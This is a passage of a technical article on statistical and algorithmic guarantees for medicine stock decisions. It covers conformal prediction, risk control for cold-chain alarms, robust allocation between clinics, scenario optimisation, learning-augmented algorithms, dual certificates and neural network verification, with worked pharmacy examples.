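Here *q*ₜ is the margin in week *t*, *e*ₜ is 1 if a stock-out occurred that week and 0 if not, and η is the step size. With a 1% target and a step size of 10 vials, each stock-out raises the margin by 9.9 vials and each week without one lowers it by 0.1. One stock-out in 100 weeks leaves the margin where it started. The rule uses only whether a stock-out occurred, so it works even if nobody counted the patients who left without the drug.

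The long-run guarantee assumes nothing about demand except that it never exceeds the forecast by more than some limit *B*. Over *T* weeks, the weekly updates change the margin by a total of η times the number of stock-outs beyond α*T*. No stock-out can occur while the margin is above *B*, so the margin never rises more than η above *B*. If the margin starts at zero or higher, the number of stock-outs can exceed α*T* by at most (*B* + η)/η.

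If *B* is 100 vials and the step size is 10, this allows 11 extra stock-outs. The pharmacy could have 11 stock-outs in its first year without violating the guarantee. Over 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, the limit is 21 stock-outs, still about twice as many as the target rate would produce.

Suppose the margin is 23 vials when an outbreak pushes demand 60 vials above the forecast for several weeks. The pharmacy runs out in the first week, and the margin rises to 32.9. It runs out again in each of the next three weeks, as the margin rises to 42.8, 52.7 and finally 62.6, which is enough. If there are no stock-outs in the following 396 weeks, the average stock-out rate is back at exactly 1%. Four consecutive stock-outs in an outbreak count the same toward the long-run guarantee as four spread over eight years, but the outbreak may be when the most patients need the drug. A step size of 40 vials would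 have limited the stock-outs to one week. It would also add nearly 40 vials to the stock after every chance stock-out, and many of those might expire.

The original version by Gibbs and Candès adjusts the α in the ranking formula instead of the margin. With the step size of 0.005 from their experiments and a 1% target, the proven limit on the gap between the actual and intended miss rates is 199/*T*, which is uninformative for the first 199 weeks. After three stock-outs in a row, the adjusted α falls below zero and the method sets an infinite margin. The proof relies on this to end a run of misses, but a pharmacy cannot order infinite stock, and in a shortage it may not be able to order any.

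Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed α often failed to contain the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, or about two years, so twenty misses in a row would lower the average by only 4 percentage points.

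The adaptive rule also introduces error when demand is stable, because it keeps moving the margin even when the margin is already right. After 99 weeks without a stock-out, the margin is 9.9 vials lower, although a quiet period does not make the next week any safer. Gui and colleagues worked out how much of this error is unavoidable. With a perfectly chosen margin and a 1% risk, a pharmacy would have about 100 stock-outs in 10,000 weeks, give or take 10. A rule that must keep the total within a narrower range has to use the wrong margin sometimes, holding too much stock after more stock-outs than expected and too little after fewer.

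A looser rule can avoid most of this. If the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of weeks, the extra error is at most the same order of magnitude as the error from learning with limited data. Gui and colleagues construct such a rule. It uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the total is about to break the limit. The looser rule seems better for a hospital, since patients gain nothing from a stock-out that brings an average back to its target.

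Other researchers have tried to make the adjustment faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) corrects past errors as new data arrive while keeping the long-run guarantee. But these methods respond only to past outcomes, so they cannot guarantee enough stock in the first week of an unexpected outbreak.

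### Missed temperature alarms

The most dangerous error for a cold shipment is a missed alarm. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from simple misses to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

Suppose a vaccine shipment consists of several boxes, each with its own sensor, and a model gives every box a risk score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm for a box if its score reaches a threshold λ. For each past shipment in which at least one box became too warm, the loss is the share of warm boxes that had no alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more alarms, so it can only reduce this loss. Let *R*(λ) be the average loss over *n* calibration shipments and *B* the largest possible loss, here 1. The developers choose the highest threshold for which

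*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next shipment with a temperature breach is then at most α. The term *B*/(*n* + 1) counts the new shipment as if the system had missed every warm box in it. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as cautious as one chosen with knowledge of the new outcome to keep the average loss over all *n* + 1 shipments at or below α. Under exchangeability, the new shipment is equally likely to be any of those *n* + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α.

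With 199 calibration shipments and a limit of 5%, the total loss has to be 9 or less, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. Suppose the developers try four thresholds:

| Alarm threshold | Total loss over 199 shipments | Bound on expected loss | Good boxes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.5 | 8.25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 6.00% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 4.75% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.50% | 14% |

The developers should choose 0.4. The formula does not limit false alarms, so they have to check separately whether staff can handle alarms on 6% of good boxes.

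All 199 calibration shipments must be ones that had a breach. If only 1% of shipments have one and the developers calibrate on every shipment, a system that never raises an alarm has an average loss of 1% and meets the 5% limit. Restricting calibration to breached shipments makes data scarce. Even if the system catches every breach in the calibration set, the developers need at least 19 breached shipments for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. Collecting 999 takes about 100,000 shipments at a 1% breach rate.

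Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on medical images, where the loss was the share of a gut polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%, tested on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, which is within the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, and many individual splits were above the limit.

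The guarantee can fail if extra alarms sometimes do harm. For example, staff might respond to an alarm by holding a shipment on a hot loading dock, and so cause a breach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that when more caution can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They restore the bound by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this may lead to a great many alarms. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a guarantee from stability, which roughly means that adding one calibration case barely changes the chosen setting.

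Successful alarms also make later calibration harder. If staff reroute a shipment and it stays cold, nobody knows whether it would have become too warm. The recorded breaches are then mostly ones the system missed, and calibrating on them alone would exaggerate the miss rate. Developers could avoid this by hiding the system's alarms from staff on some shipments, but only if another safeguard protects the medicine.

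### Tests in logistics and hospitals

The largest recent logistics tests concern online shopping. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2025) used more than five million orders from July 2023 to November 2024 to forecast how many days early or late each order would arrive. It reported gains over the retailer's fixed transit tables of up to 14% in accuracy and up to 75% in identifying late deliveries. These appear to be percentage points, judging by the figures in the follow-up paper, *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026).

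In the follow-up, the retailer's tables identified 3.8% of late deliveries, while a conformal forecast designed to favour later dates identified 79.4%. An ordinary regression model without conformal calibration identified 75.2%, so most of the improvement came from replacing the tables with machine learning.

Split conformal ranges with targets of 80%, 90% and 95% contained the actual delivery time in 82%, 91% and 95% of cases. Ranges from an uncalibrated classifier contained it in only 43%, 60% and 77%. All the test orders were more recent than the calibration orders, so these results suggest that the errors stayed fairly similar over time. A quantile random forest, a standard method without the proven guarantee of conformal prediction, also met all three targets, with narrower ranges.

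Both studies excluded orders that arrived more than ten days early or late. This is a sensible way to remove faulty records from shopping data, but in a hospital, delays that long could cause a stock-out.

Ye and colleagues also simulated 38,416 orders from the Chinese retailer JD.com to see whether the forecasts improved the choice of warehouse and carrier. Two of the conformal methods lowered total cost by about 7% and reduced late deliveries from 5.7% of orders to just under 4%. Unfilled demand was the same with every forecast, at 0.062 units per order. The researchers also show that a forecast can meet its coverage guarantee exactly while giving every order the same distribution of delivery times, which leads to poor choices for individual orders. Related work uses conformal ranges in robust optimisation, a way of planning for the worst outcome within a range. *Sequential Conformal Calibration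 under Recursive Selection* (2026) deals with calibration across successive supply stages.

The evidence from hospitals is thinner and mostly concerns patients rather than stock. In *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, conformal ranges for hourly arrivals contained the actual number 91.4% of the time with a 90% target and 94.0% of the time with a 95% target. The 90% range was 15.5 patients wide on average. The researchers calibrated the ranges on only 14 days of data, which cannot cover a full year's seasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (2025) applies conformal prediction to individual patients' drug needs. A pharmacy cannot simply add such ranges together to get a range for its total demand, because different patients' needs can rise at the same time.

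Blood banks have a demand problem closer to the pharmacy's, but with much less room for a safety margin. Platelets typically have three to five days of shelf life left when they reach a hospital, according to *Demand forecasting for platelet usage*. In the Canadian system it describes, regional blood centres see hospitals' orders but not actual demand, so a margin based on their records would cover orders rather than patients' needs. *A robust autonomous method for blood demand forecasting*, by Turkulainen, Wemelsfelder and colleagues, presents a system that automatically selects a forecasting method, because no single method works everywhere and one that has done well may not continue to do so. This can improve the forecasts, but it does not by itself bound their errors.

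When shelf life or storage limits the margin, a supplier can estimate how much coverage the available stock provides. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates the resulting coverage, with inventory demand as one suggested use. Its main guarantee is approximate and applies to predictions with a finite list of possible outcomes. A blood bank with a fixed limit of 12 spare units could make a simpler estimate from its calibration errors. If demand exceeded the forecast by more than 12 units in 19 of 199 past periods, the probability of running short in the next period is about 10%. Recalibration cannot lower that figure, so the blood bank would need better forecasts, more frequent deliveries or a neighbour that can lend it stock.

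## From a bounded forecast to a bounded order or allocation

Dividing scarce stock among clinics requires a guarantee on the allocation itself, because a planner can have a valid upper limit on demand for every clinic and still allocate the stock poorly. The limits may add up to more than the stock, and demand may exceed different clinics' limits in different weeks.

### Two clinics and 100 vials

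Suppose two clinics share a weekly delivery of 100 vials. Demand at each clinic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 vials, averaging 40 vials at clinic A and 35 at clinic B. The 95% upper limits are 60 and 55 vials. Both limits are correct, but they add up to 115 vials, 15 more than the delivery.

Two 95% limits also guarantee only that both clinics will stay within their limits in 90% of weeks. Each limit fails in 5% of weeks, and if those weeks never overlap, one clinic or the other exceeds its limit in 10% of weeks. The planner could restore the joint guarantee to 95% by raising each limit to 97.5% (a Bonferroni correction), but the limits would then be about 64 and 59 vials, or 123 in total.

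A limit calibrated on total demand can be much tighter, because a busy week at one clinic is often an ordinary week at the other. If the two demands are independent, the 95% limit on the total is 103 vials, and 100 vials cover total demand in 93% of weeks. If they always rose and fell together, the limit would be 115 and the planner would gain nothing. The planner doesn't need to know how the demands are related to use conformal calibration, because it ranks past errors in the forecast of the total, which already reflect that relationship.

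A clinic can run out even when there are enough vials in total, if the vials must leave the central store before anyone knows the demand. If clinic A gets 53 vials and clinic B gets 47, both have enough in only 72% of weeks. In three-quarters of the other weeks, the 100 vials are enough to meet the combined demand, but some are at the wrong clinic.

### Planning for the worst demand in a set

Robust optimisation chooses the decision whose worst outcome, over a stated set of possible demands, is the least bad. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the vials sent to each clinic, *d*_A and *d*_B the demands, and *U* the set. To limit the total shortage, the planner solves

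minimise over *x*_A + *x*_B ≤ 100: the maximum over (*d*_A, *d*_B) in *U* of [(*d*_A − *x*_A)⁺ + (*d*_B − *x*_B)⁺]

where the plus sign means that a surplus counts as zero. A computer does not have to try every demand in the set. For a set with straight edges, the worst shortage always occurs at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.

The shape of *U* affects whether the worst-case calculation helps the planner choose a split. If *U* contains every demand up to 60 at clinic A and 55 at clinic B, the worst case is that both reach their limits. The shortage is then 15 vials for any split of the 100 vials that gives clinic A between 45 and 60, so the calculation does not help the planner choose among them. If total demand is also limited to 103, both clinics cannot reach their maximum together. A split of 53 and 47 then achieves the smallest worst-case shortage, which is 8 vials.

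Each of these three limits holds at 95%, so all three are guaranteed to hold together at only 85%. Conformal calibration can set them jointly. The current limits allow margins of 20, 20 and 28 vials above the forecasts of 40, 35 and 75. For each past week, the planner finds the smallest factor by which these margins must be multiplied to cover that week's demand. With 199 weeks and a 95% target, the method uses the tenth largest factor. If that factor is 1.2, the limits become 64, 59 and about 109 vials, and the worst shortage with the 53–47 split is 12 vials, compared with 23 without the limit on the total.

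*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) proves that the set's coverage guarantee also applies to the decision. If the planner fixes the split before seeing demand, and the shortage is at most 12 vials for every demand in the set, then the actual shortage is at most 12 vials with at least 95% probability. The proof assumes the same exchangeability as the forecast, and the 95% is again an average over calibration sets.

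### A test with grocery orders

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 97 days of sales data from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong Maicai, covering 898 stores. A neural network forecast seven days of demand, and the planner had to fix all seven days' orders in advance. The researchers calibrated on about 6,500 store-product combinations and tested on 500 others. To test the orders under disruption, they multiplied each test demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4.

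With a coverage target of 90%, the best conformal orders cost 7.7% less than orders based directly on the forecast, 20% less than orders that used the most similar past cases, and 27% less than orders that ignored the current forecast and protected against the whole historical range. Raising the target from 50% to 90% increased the cost of the best conformal orders by only about 1.3%. At every target, the lowest-cost orders came from sets that limited the total deviation over the week, much like the limit on total demand for the two clinics.

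The test somewhat favoured cautious orders, because the random factor raised demand by 10% on average. The calibration cases also came from the same seven days as the test cases. A pharmacist ordering on Sunday night would have to calibrate on earlier weeks, which may differ from the coming one.

Some planners would find it easier to choose an acceptable cost than a coverage level. Zhao and colleagues offer them robust satisficing, which looks for an order that satisfies

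cost − target ≤ *k* × forecast error

for every possible demand, with *k* as small as possible. The number *k* measures fragility, or how fast the cost can overshoot the target as the forecast gets worse. If demand has no upper limit, *k* is simply the cost of a missing unit and cannot distinguish a good order from a bad one. The researchers therefore capped demand at its historical maximum, or at the forecast if that was higher.

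The targets ranged from 5% to 40% above the cost of a perfect order. With the strictest target, the method found an order for 67% of the test cases, compared with 15% for a version based on historical demand instead of a forecast. In the cases that every version could solve, the orders cost an average of 46% more than perfect ones, exceeding the 5% target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the overshoot only in proportion to the forecast error. A coverage level better suits a hospital that needs a firm limit on shortages.

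### When a model stands in for a constraint

So far the planner has known the constraints an order must satisfy, such as a total of at most 100 vials. Sometimes the planner can only tell whether an option is acceptable by using a trained model. For example, a model might predict the highest temperature a vaccine shipment will reach with a given route, carrier and packaging. The planner then looks for the cheapest combination whose predicted highest temperature is at most 8°C.

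Searching for the cheapest option tends to select combinations that the model gets wrong. Suppose 100 cheap combinations would all reach 8.5°C, and the model predicts less than 8°C for five of them. Every safe combination costs more, so the search picks one of those five. The chosen shipment will get too warm, even though the model was right about 95% of the unsafe combinations.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, require the whole predicted range to meet the constraint. If the limit is 8°C and the calibrated margin for a shipment is 0.9°C, the predicted temperature must be at most 7.1°C. A second model widens the margin for shipments where it predicts larger errors. Both models must be of a type, such as a decision tree or simple neural network, that an optimiser can translate into linear constraints and yes-or-no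 variables.

The researchers tried this on two problems. In one, the optimiser designed a chemical reactor that had to produce a minimum flow. With a 90% target, the conformal designs met the true requirement in at least 90 of 100 test problems with each of four model types. Ordinary learned constraints always fell short of 90%. An alternative that trains up to 50 models and requires most of them to agree came close only with neural networks. The conformal designs were about 7% worse on the optimiser's objective than the alternative's, but the computer found them about 100 times faster.

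The other problem was to choose from 25 commodities the cheapest food-aid basket that met 12 nutritional requirements and that recipients would find palatable. Again, only the conformal method reached 90%, and costs differed by about 1%. The researchers used another neural network to judge palatability because nobody could ask recipients about the new baskets.

The guarantee needs an assumption that ordinary conformal prediction does not, because the optimiser chooses the new case, which is therefore not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among truly acceptable options and likewise among unacceptable ones, the predicted range is equally likely to be correct whether or not the option passes the constraint. The shipping example violates this assumption even with a margin, because an unsafe combination can pass only if its range is wrong. The researchers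 acknowledge that the assumption could fail, and checked that it held approximately in their experiments. A planner could reduce the risk by limiting the search to routes and packaging with a track record.

### Choosing the split directly from past weeks

In the scenario approach, the planner collects data from *m* past weeks and finds the best decision that would have worked in all of them. This requires neither a forecast nor a set of a chosen shape. For the two clinics, the planner chooses the number of vials for clinic A that gives the lowest limit on total shortage that would have held in every recorded week. Clinic B gets the rest of the 100 vials.

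A few extreme weeks determine the answer, and removing the others would not change it. If the problem is convex, there are at most *d* of these decisive weeks, where *d* is the number of quantities the planner chooses (2 here). If the coming week breaks the limit, it would have been decisive if it had been in the data. Each of the *m* + 1 weeks (the *m* past weeks and the coming one) is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the coming week breaks the limit is at most *d*/(*m* + 1). With 199 past weeks, this bound is 2/200, or 1%.

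The planner can lower the limit by discarding some bad weeks. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes a procedure that solves the problem, removes the *d* decisive weeks and repeats. After *r* weeks have been removed, the average failure probability is at most (*r* + *d*)/(*m* + 1). Removing eight of the 199 weeks raises this bound from 1% to 5%. The paper also shows that conformal prediction is the special case in which the planner chooses only one quantity, the margin, and discards the largest errors.

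For a guarantee about the particular weeks that the planner collected, they give a bound on the chance that the true failure probability exceeds a level ε:

Σ C(*m*, *i*) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *r* + *d* − 1.

If no weeks are removed, the planner needs 473 weeks for the two clinics to be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1%. For a single order-up-to level, the planner would need 299 weeks.

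The amount of data required grows with the number of clinics. If 25 clinics share a fixed delivery, the planner chooses 24 amounts and a shortage limit, so even an average failure probability of 1% requires 2,499 weeks of data, or 48 years. The conformal set for the two clinics had only one calibrated number, the stretch factor, so a similar set for 25 clinics would need 99 weeks for the same probability. However, the planner must choose the shape of the set in advance, and a poor choice keeps the guarantee but makes the shortage limit needlessly high.

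### Stock levels along a supply chain

Medicines often pass through several stores, such as a national store, a regional store and then a hospital. The hospital can run short because its own stock level was too low or because a store further up had nothing to send. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* sets a stock level for each stage so that the whole chain meets a target. Each level counts the stock at that stage and every stage below it. Levels further up the chain have to cover demand over a longer period. Patients get all their medicine only if demand stays within every level.

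The targets come from an extension of the newsvendor formula. In the main simulation, holding a unit costs 2 in total across three stages and a missing unit costs 9, so the best probability of meeting all demand is 9/11, or 81.8%. The same theory gives targets of 90.9% for the hospital's level alone and 86.4% for the lowest two levels together.

The method sets one level at a time:

1. Split the calibration cases, each a complete planning cycle, into three groups.
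2. Use the first group to set a hospital level that covers 90.9% of cases.
3. In the second group, keep only the cases in which the hospital level was enough, and set a regional level that covers 95% of them.
4. In the third group, keep only the cases in which both levels were enough, and set a national level that covers 94.7% of them.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 81.8%. At each stage, the remaining calibration cases and a new case that has reached that stage are exchangeable because none of them affected the earlier levels, so the usual ranking argument applies.

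Reusing the same calibration cases at every stage can break the guarantee. Yang, Liu, Wang and Li give an example with random numbers between 0 and 1. The first stage should accept the lower half of the numbers, and the second should accept the upper half of those that remain, so a new number should pass both with a probability of at least 1/4. Forty calibration numbers divide the range into 41 gaps, and a new number is equally likely to fall in any of them. The conformal formula sets the first threshold at the 21st smallest number. If the 21 numbers up to and including that threshold are reused to set the second, the formula puts it at the 11th smallest. A new number then passes both stages only if it falls in one of the ten gaps between the thresholds, which has a probability of 10/41, or about 24.4%, slightly below the required 25%.

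The problem is that the number that sets the first threshold always passes it, whereas a new number may not. Excluding that number raises the probability to 11/41, a correction that is always valid if the forecasting models stay fixed. It may not be enough if the planner retrains the model for the next stage on results from the same cases, because the retrained model may fit them unusually well. In the worst case, the planner then loses one place in the ranking for each reused case, but using fresh cases avoids this.

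In the simulation, the researchers trained a deliberately imperfect model on 1,000 planning cycles and calibrated it on another 1,000, repeating this 100 times. Coverage averaged 81.98%, just above the target of 81.82%, but fell below the target in 45 of the 100 repetitions. A Bonferroni correction gave 88.4% coverage because it counts a cycle twice if two levels fail together. The sequential method cost 5.5% less. That saving applies when a missing unit costs only 4.5 times as much as holding one, and a hospital stocking a life-saving drug would set a much higher target.

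Fresh groups use up data quickly. With ten stages and only 300 calibration cases, at least one level was infinite in 33 of 50 runs, while the Bonferroni levels were always finite. Some valid ways of reusing data were also cheaper than fresh groups in all six settings tested. Even reuse without a guarantee came very close to the target in a version of the main simulation, so testing alone might not have revealed the flaw.

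The researchers also tried the method on real data in chronological order. They had no hospital records, so they used hourly bicycle rentals as the demand in an imaginary three-stage chain. The models learned from data up to early January 2012, and the test ran from July to December:

| Forecasting model | Calibration | All demand met (target 81.8%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | None | 53.0% | 3,267 |
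| Linear quantile regression | Fresh groups | 81.4% | 2,700 |
| Linear quantile regression | Bonferroni | 91.2% | 2,723 |
| Gradient boosting | None | 46.2% | 3,407 |
| Gradient boosting | Fresh groups | 80.5% | 2,650 |
| Gradient boosting | Bonferroni | 89.6% | 2,619 |

Calibrating on more recent data corrected most of the shortfall caused by old forecasts. When the researchers shuffled the dates, the uncalibrated models met all demand in 84% and 86% of cycles, so the failure came from changes over time. Groups calibrated on recent data still fell slightly short of the target, because the guarantee assumes that cycles are independent and come from an unchanging process. The extra stock from the Bonferroni correction made up for this, and with gradient boosting it also lowered the cost. A hospital that expects demand to change may therefore prefer the Bonferroni correction, even though it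 is cruder.

### Limiting the damage from a bad forecast

Calibration relies on the assumption that past errors resemble future ones, which algorithms with predictions, also called learning-augmented algorithms, do not require. Their guarantees limit the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost in hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the forecast is right, and robustness is the worst ratio whatever the forecast.

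For example, a clinic may need a vaccine refrigerator for an unknown number of days, and renting one costs 1 unit a day while buying one costs 100. Without a forecast, the manager can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100 if the clinic still needs it, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. With a forecast, the manager could buy on day 50 if the forecast is 100 days or more, and on day 200 otherwise. This costs at most 1.5 times the best choice in hindsight if the forecast is right, and at most 3 times if it is wrong.

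*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024) proves the general rule that, for any λ the manager chooses between 0 and 1, the consistency is 1 + λ and the robustness is 1 + 1/λ. A smaller λ means relying more on the forecast. The refrigerator example uses λ = 0.5, which gives limits of 1.5 and 3. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) averages the two limits, weighted by how accurate the forecast is. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the average for the refrigerator is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.65, which is better than the ratio of 2 without a forecast. Below about 67% accuracy, the manager would do better to ignore the forecast.

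Dinitz, Fineman and Umboh (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms for Nonclairvoyant Joint Replenishment Problem with Deadlines*, prove a result of this kind for inventory. A buyer receives requests for *n* types of item and has to meet each request by its deadline. Ordering several items together saves money, so it pays to wait, but the buyer sees only a predicted deadline for each request. The algorithm's cost, divided by the best possible cost, is

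O(min(η^(1/3) log^(2/3)(*n*), √η, √*n*)),

where η is at most *n*² and counts how often the predictions put items in the wrong order, by a measure that the researchers call instantaneous item inversions. The O means "up to a constant factor". If the predictions have no inversions, the algorithm does about as well as one that knows the true deadlines. However bad they are, the ratio grows no faster than √*n*, which is also the limit without predictions.

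This worst-case bound is weak for a hospital. With 2,000 product lines, √*n* is about 45, so the bound allows a cost of 45 times the lowest possible, multiplied by an unknown constant. It also limits the cost of ordering rather than the number of stock-outs, because in the model the supplier can always deliver by the deadline.

Protection against bad forecasts is useful because following a simple forecast often costs more than ignoring it. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) compared ordering by the forecast with a rule that uses only past demand. Following the forecast was cheaper in 17% of test cases from a chain of shops, 18% of those based on Wikipedia traffic and 64% of those from restaurants. The paper also proposes a policy that does not require advance knowledge of the forecast's quality. In all three datasets, this policy performed closer to the better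 option than a random choice between the two did.

Algorithms that perform better when forecasts are good usually have a weaker worst-case guarantee. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves this for buying energy: the closer an algorithm must come to the lowest possible cost when its advice is right, the weaker the guarantee it can offer when the advice is wrong. The guarantee can also weaken suddenly. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that for some algorithms, an arbitrarily small forecast error is enough to drop the guarantee from the consistency limit, which holds for a perfect forecast, to the robustness limit, which holds for any forecast. Forecasts of medicine demand are almost never exactly right, so a hospital should ask how the guarantee changes with the size of the error.

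### Checking an allocation with prices

An AI system may propose an allocation without proof that it is good. If the problem is a linear programme, as in Sierra Leone's allocation system, a short calculation can show how far the proposal is from the best possible allocation.

Suppose the planner judges that a vial does 3 units of good at clinic A, where patients have no alternative drug, and 2 units at clinic B. The clinics can use at most 60 and 55 vials, and 100 are available. An AI system proposes 50 vials for each, which is worth 3 × 50 + 2 × 50 = 250. To find a limit on every possible allocation, the planner puts a price of 2 on each vial in stock and an extra price of 1 on each vial that clinic A can use. Then

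3*x*_A + 2*x*_B = 2(*x*_A + *x*_B) + *x*_A ≤ 2 × 100 + 60 = 260.

No allocation can be worth more than 260, so the proposal is within 10 units, or 4%, of the best. Mathematicians call such a set of prices a dual solution. The limit of 260 is exact here, because sending 60 vials to clinic A and 40 to clinic B reaches it.

Anyone can supply the prices, including the AI system itself. A checker only has to confirm that they are not negative and that they add up to at least the good done by a vial at each clinic, here 2 + 1 for clinic A and 2 for clinic B. Bad prices cannot make a poor allocation look good, because any prices that pass this check give a correct limit. Prices of 2.5 and 0.5, for example, give a limit of 280, which shows only that the proposal is within 30 units of the best. The check takes very little computing, even for thousands of clinics, and does not depend on how the system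 produced its proposal.

Shadow prices can also be easier to predict than allocations. If a vial does 3 units of good at clinic A and 2.99 at clinic B, the best split is 60 vials to A and 40 to B. If the figure for B rises to 3.01, the best split jumps to 45 and 55, but the shadow price of a vial, which is the good one more vial would do, moves only from 2.99 to 3. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (2026) notes that predicted actions are fragile in this way and designs algorithms that use predicted shadow prices instead.

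The certificate applies only to the problem as the planner wrote it. If clinic B turns out to need 80 vials, the 60–40 split was optimal for the wrong demand. The planner can reduce this risk by certifying the robust version of the problem, which is also a linear programme when the set of possible demands has straight edges.

### When one hospital's caution empties another's shelf

A larger safety margin protects the hospital that orders it, but when supply is limited, the extra vials leave fewer for others. Suppose clinic A orders first and takes 64 vials, its upper limit in the calibrated set. Its risk of a stock-out in a given week falls from 14% under the 53–47 split to 2%. Clinic B is left with 36 vials, and its risk rises from 16% to 47%. Clinic A's guarantee is still correct, but the two clinics together now have about 25 stock-outs a year instead of 15.

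The same can happen on a national scale. If 50 hospitals like the earlier pharmacy stopped relying on the bell curve and raised their order-up-to levels from 64 vials to 140, they would order 3,800 extra vials. A manufacturer that can make 100 more vials a week than the hospitals use would need 38 weeks to catch up. Until then, the hospitals that ordered last might have fewer vials than before.

Adaptive margins could make a shortage worse. Under the adaptive rule described earlier, with a step size of 10 vials, each stock-out raises a hospital's margin by 9.9 vials. If a shortage leaves all 50 hospitals without the drug in the same week, this raises their next orders by a total of 495 vials when the wholesaler has none to spare. A hospital should therefore raise its margin only after stock-outs caused by high demand, not those caused by a missed delivery.

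Tests on a single buyer cannot detect these effects. In Zhao and colleagues' grocery study, for instance, the buyer can order any quantity, so extra stock in one store never reduces what another can get.

Sharing a reserve avoids much of the conflict. If the central store sends 45 vials to clinic A and 40 to clinic B, and keeps 15 for whichever runs low, both clinics have enough in 88% of weeks, compared with 72% when it sends everything at the start. This works only if the reserve can reach a clinic before it runs out.

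## Proving what a neural network can output

Unlike conformal prediction, neural network verification works from the model's internal formula and proves worst-case limits on the output for every input in a stated region. The proof remains valid if demand shifts, as long as the inputs stay inside that region.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem in one line. Given a network *f*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* on its outputs, decide whether

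for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) is true.

A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It may prove the statement, find a counterexample (an input that satisfies *P* but whose output violates *Q*), or run out of time.

For a network that orders medicines, a pharmacist might want to prove that:

- no order is larger than the capacity of the store;
- the order is never zero when stock is critically low;
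- a higher stock count never leads to a larger order, if everything else stays the same;
- a stock count that is off by up to 5% changes the order by no more than 2 vials.

The limits on capacity and zero orders each concern one input, but the requirements about higher stock and miscounted stock compare the network's orders for two inputs, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VNN-LIB, the standard language for such questions, could not describe several networks at once until 2026. Developers who retrain their network every quarter could use the same feature to ask whether the new network's orders ever differ from the old one's by more than 5 vials.

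### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs. One is a target stock level *t*, which a forecasting model has set somewhere between 50 and 70 vials. The other is the stock on the shelf, *s*, between 0 and 20 vials. The order is

*q* = ReLU(*t* − *s*) + 0.5 × ReLU(*s* − 10).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. ReLUs are among the most common building blocks of neural networks, and a practical network has hundreds or thousands of them. The first term here is the pharmacist's rule of ordering up to the target. The second is a quirk that training might produce, which adds half a vial for every vial of stock above 10. The store holds 72 vials, and the pharmacist wants a proof that *q* never exceeds 72.

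Interval arithmetic passes ranges through the network one step at a time. The difference *t* − *s* lies between 50 − 20 = 30 and 70 − 0 = 70, and ReLU doesn't change it. The difference *s* − 10 lies between −10 and 10, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 10, and half of that lies between 0 and 5. Adding the two ranges puts the order between 30 and 75. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit of 72. An order of 75 would require an empty shelf for the first term and 20 vials on the shelf for the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same stock.

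Splitting the region at *s* = 10 fixes this. With 10 vials or fewer on the shelf, the second term is zero and the order is at most 70. With 10 or more, the first term is at most 60 and the second at most 5, so the order is at most 65. These two cases cover every stock level, which proves that no order exceeds 70.

Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. They compute a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, they split the region, or split into cases by whether a particular ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off. They repeat this on each part until they have proved every part or found a counterexample.

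A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. Between *s* = 0 and *s* = 20, the graph of ReLU(*s* − 10) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, which is *s*/2. Therefore

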